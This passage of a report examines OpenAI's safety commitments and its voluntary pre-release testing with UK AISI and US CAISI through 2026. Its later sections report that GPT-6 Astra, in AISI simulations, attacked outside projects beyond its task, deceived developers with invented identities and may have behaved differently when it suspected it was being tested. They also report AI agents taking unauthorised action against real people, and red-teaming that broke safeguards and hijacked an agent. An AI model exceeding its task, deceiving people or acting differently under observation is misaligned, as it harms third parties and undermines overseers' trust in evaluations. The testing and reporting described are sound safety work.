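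OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with prohibited hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences, such as automated filters, had to catch the remaining requests. In simulated tests with tempting targets outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

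The pause is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's policy can affect its behaviour, since the company accepted what it called great cost and delay. But the halt was only partial, with some work on Astra continuing under stricter security, and the break-in had prompted the two-week pause at least as much as the threshold had. OpenAI also seems not to have updated the framework first, as it had expected to. On 18 August it was still promising a revision, and on 28 September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

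### Later ratings

Two later assessments considered more than the kind of policy document that Gray had found hard to judge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

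OpenAI came first with 83.3%, equal to 25 of the 30 questions. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, not including OpenAI, scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks, and gave no credit for work a company had kept private, though they acknowledged that a company might have kept a promise without publishing proof. The exclusion of press reports matters more for OpenAI, because its score could not reflect journalists' reports that it gave its Superalignment team far too little computing power.

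The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, considers more evidence about behaviour. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety incidents, military use and the treatment of whistleblowers as well as published policies. OpenAI came second with a C (2.28 on a scale where an A is 4.0), down from a C+ in the previous edition. Anthropic led with 2.66.

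| Area | OpenAI's grade |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ |
| Current harms | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ |
| Existential safety | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C |
| Information sharing | B- |

The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The index has weaknesses. Each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators, and the individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot trace a C back to the evidence. The index also uses whether a company answered the institute's own survey as an indicator.

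Several of the Future of Life Institute's recommendations to OpenAI concern problems that date from the first Preparedness Framework. The institute wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, make its thresholds measurable, and commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses one. It also found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training.

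## The testing agreement and what OpenAI did afterwards

In May 2023, more than five months before the summit, Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. All three agreed to let British officials test their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June Sunak told a London technology conference that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

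The public wording was looser than the agreement TIME describes. "Priority" access does not have to be early, so a company could arguably keep the promise by giving officials good access to a model already on sale. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that nobody had explained what the companies would share. It also warned that, with no law in place, the companies could influence how Britain approached the safety of their own products.

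Officials had negotiated the agreement's wording with the companies but not the technical details. They asked for the model weights, which would have allowed a much deeper examination than typing questions into a chat window. The companies refused to consider handing them over, because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite the same demand from others. The government soon found that it could run the tests it wanted through a chat window and dropped the request. Officials privately conceded that the request had been a mistake.

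The tests therefore ran on the companies' own computers, where staff might watch them. Some researchers worried that a company could then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to log AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Testers could, for instance, ask about a harmless virus to find out whether a model could help with a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute would ask for weights again if it needed them.

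### The wording of the testing statement

Besides OpenAI and the other companies, the UK government's testing statement names ten countries and the European Union. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, is not among them. The governments said they planned to:

- invest in their own ability to test models and research safety
- share test results, where they safely could, with other countries where a model would be in use
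- exchange staff and collaborate on research
- work towards shared testing methods and, in time, shared standards

In the statement, the companies mostly acknowledge responsibilities. Participants agreed that new models must be rigorously assessed for risks before and after deployment, and that developers are responsible for devising and carrying out safety tests. External testing is listed under the responsibilities of governments, which "recognise their increasing role" in ensuring it happens. The closest thing to a promise from OpenAI is a "shared ambition" to work together on putting these points into practice. The statement does not oblige companies to hand over models, or specify which models governments would test, how long they would have, or what would follow from a bad result.

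The statement also gives each government a role in testing models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI means the United States. It adds that governments of countries where a model is only used keep their responsibilities, so Britain kept a claim to test American models, though a weaker one than its role as host might suggest.

Sunak described something firmer in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. A week earlier, he had said that the companies already trusted Britain with "privileged access" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), and he now welcomed their agreement to "deepen" it. The testing statement does not mention privileged access. Either the companies agreed to more at the summit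 than the government published, or Sunak overstated what they had agreed.

Observers read the deal differently. Gill took it to mean that developers would submit their models for testing. UKTN (2023) found it unclear whether the deal was voluntary or binding. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* called it non-binding and found it unclear which models governments would test, or when. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, seems to have thought it voluntary. In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, which otherwise celebrates the deal, he warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually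 but preferred to move quickly without laws.

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, raised a different objection. She was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table. Axios reported that she praised the testing commitments but saw a risk of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" over the economy and social institutions. Better tests would not address this risk, since a company can pass them all and remain just as dominant.

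### The dispute of April 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not given AISI access to them. Anthropic had already released Claude 3 without AISI testing it. Only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the Bletchley commitments appeared to have fallen through, and called this a strong signal that companies should not be trusted to keep safety promises that conflict with their business interests.

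The companies gave different explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Unnamed people at the companies worried about leaked trade secrets and delayed releases. None of those quoted denied having made a commitment.

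Readers of the newsletter questioned whether there had been such an agreement. One commenter suspected that the claim was a misunderstanding, exaggerated as people repeated it, and that the companies had agreed to nothing beyond the testing statement. Another thought a verbal agreement was likely, given Sunak's speech and the companies' failure to deny it, and concluded that the companies had broken the spirit of that agreement but no written promise. The newsletter's opening paragraph now describes the evidence more carefully. On another forum, a participant said that people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had privately told them that Politico's article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. This report is anonymous and second-hand, and the participant had heard nothing that clarified what the companies had promised.

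UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published a month later, fits Politico's account of the testing better than it fits the denials. In it, the institute mentioned testing one frontier model before deployment. It also reported "real engagement" from leading companies since "the testing agreement at Bletchley", though that engagement could mean access or meetings. TIME later identified three models that AISI had tested before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The list may be incomplete, but its only OpenAI model came out in December 2024, more than a year after the summit.

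The accusation that OpenAI broke a promise made at Bletchley is harder to support, because the published text contains no such promise. The accusation has a better basis in the Downing Street meeting, where Altman personally agreed to access before release, if TIME's account is right. OpenAI then launched GPT-4o in May 2024 with no public sign that AISI had tested it first. Even if Altman did agree, OpenAI could have argued that the word "priority" in the version Sunak announced did not require access before release.

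OpenAI's February 2025 update mentions Bletchley commitments but never says what they were. It also lists the system cards OpenAI had published "since signing the voluntary commitments", beginning with the one for DALL·E 3, which came out before the summit. In that passage, at least, OpenAI must have meant an earlier set of promises, most likely those it made to the White House. The update therefore shows that OpenAI was content to be associated with commitments at Bletchley, but it shows little about whether the company thought it had to give AISI access to its unreleased models.

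### The American agreement and the test of o1

On 29 August 2024, OpenAI announced a formal testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. The agreement also provided for collaboration with the institute's British partner, AISI. As in the testing statement, the company's own government took the lead. According to the February 2025 update, the agreement led to tests of o1-preview and o1, two models that reason at length before answering. The update gives no dates for the o1-preview test.

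According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the two institutes had access to o1 for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on 5 December 2024. They published a summary on 18 December. They ran separate tests of hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

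| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% solved | 35% solved |
| "Apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 cybersecurity challenges | UK | 36% solved | 46% solved |
| Improving other AI models, where 100% is the most that humans have managed | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 50% solved | 67% solved |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 57% solved | 58% solved |

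In biology, the American institute found that o1 did about as well as the best comparison model on multiple-choice research questions, and better when it could use specialist software. AISI did not publish its biology findings.

The institutes judged o1 roughly level with existing models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges none of the others could. The two sets of hacking results conflict, which shows how much they depend on the choice of tasks. The version tested had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers worked around this but warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher. They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

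A result like this cannot prove that a model is safe. Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out every danger, and that some necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies. The institutes did not report whether OpenAI had changed o1 in response. TIME found this typical of AISI, which often kept both its results and the companies' reactions confidential, citing security and intellectual property.

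### Testing the safeguards in 2025

By 2025 the institutes were doing more than measuring the capabilities of finished models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects, one with AISI and one with the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In May, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It started before the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, in July and GPT-5 in August, and continued through both. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, the written reasoning of the models that monitor users, and versions of its models with some of the usual restrictions removed. It also switched off some defences so that they could test others separately. The testers did not get the models' weights, but they had far more access than the chat window that officials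 had settled for in 2023.

The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some flaws in the product, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters, and AISI then tested the safeguards again. AISI judged that they had become substantially stronger. Towards the end its testers could still find ways around the whole system, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

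CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent too, but did its main security testing on the released product. It found two flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. An attack that combined both flaws with a trick on the AI model itself worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

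This is OpenAI's own account of a partnership it wanted to promote, though the details are specific and not all flattering. It is the clearest evidence that government testing has made OpenAI's products safer. Most of that benefit came from months of repeated attacks and repairs. The testing statement emphasized evaluations before and after deployment and barely covered this kind of work.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

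In spring 2026 UK AISI published the results of a test of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. It called the model one of the strongest it had tested, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. It is unclear from AISI's summary whether the institute had access to the model before its release.

AISI almost certainly tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released, included AISI's findings. AISI had placed the model in simulations of hard cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, to see whether it would attack outside software projects to complete its task.

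When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 runs, and in some cases invented identities to deceive the projects' developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took them in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. AISI also tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no case of it doing so unprompted.

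The hacking results contrast with OpenAI's own simulations, in which Astra never went after tempting targets outside its task. OpenAI had cautioned that its test included only two planted targets and could not show that the model would respect every boundary. AISI's result supports this caution and is a good reason to have someone other than OpenAI write some of the tests. On 28 September AISI added that Astra behaved this way more often than OpenAI's previous models.

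A major uncertainty is whether Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that its surroundings were simulated. If so, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. AISI was still investigating this question when OpenAI released the model.

Government testing has also brought risks. In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI exercise, some running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

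### The position in December 2026

OpenAI still gives AISI access by choice. In 2025 it called its agreements with both institutes voluntary, and no British law has since required it to submit a model. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI companies, but it had put none before Parliament by January 2025. That month, Irving described AISI's situation to TIME as "a purely voluntary regime". He acknowledged that this made it hard for AISI to avoid depending on good relations with the companies.

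Sunak had left office by then, and later came to see the voluntary system as a success. He told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that companies like OpenAI were working well with the testers in London, so "the right thing to do here is not to regulate."

Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, is more worried. On 30 November 2026 he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

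- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants to agree the compact during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The G20 summit will take place in Manchester in November 2027, but Barker (2026) thought Burnham's timetable could change dramatically (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

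The compact's main additions to the testing statement would be prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on how a company manages its risks, as well as on what its models can do. The compact could also include China, a G20 member that was absent from the 2023 agreement on testing. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he has not announced a duty to submit models. He planned to speak to Altman within days. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Unless Parliament turns those standards into law, OpenAI will remain free to refuse a British test.
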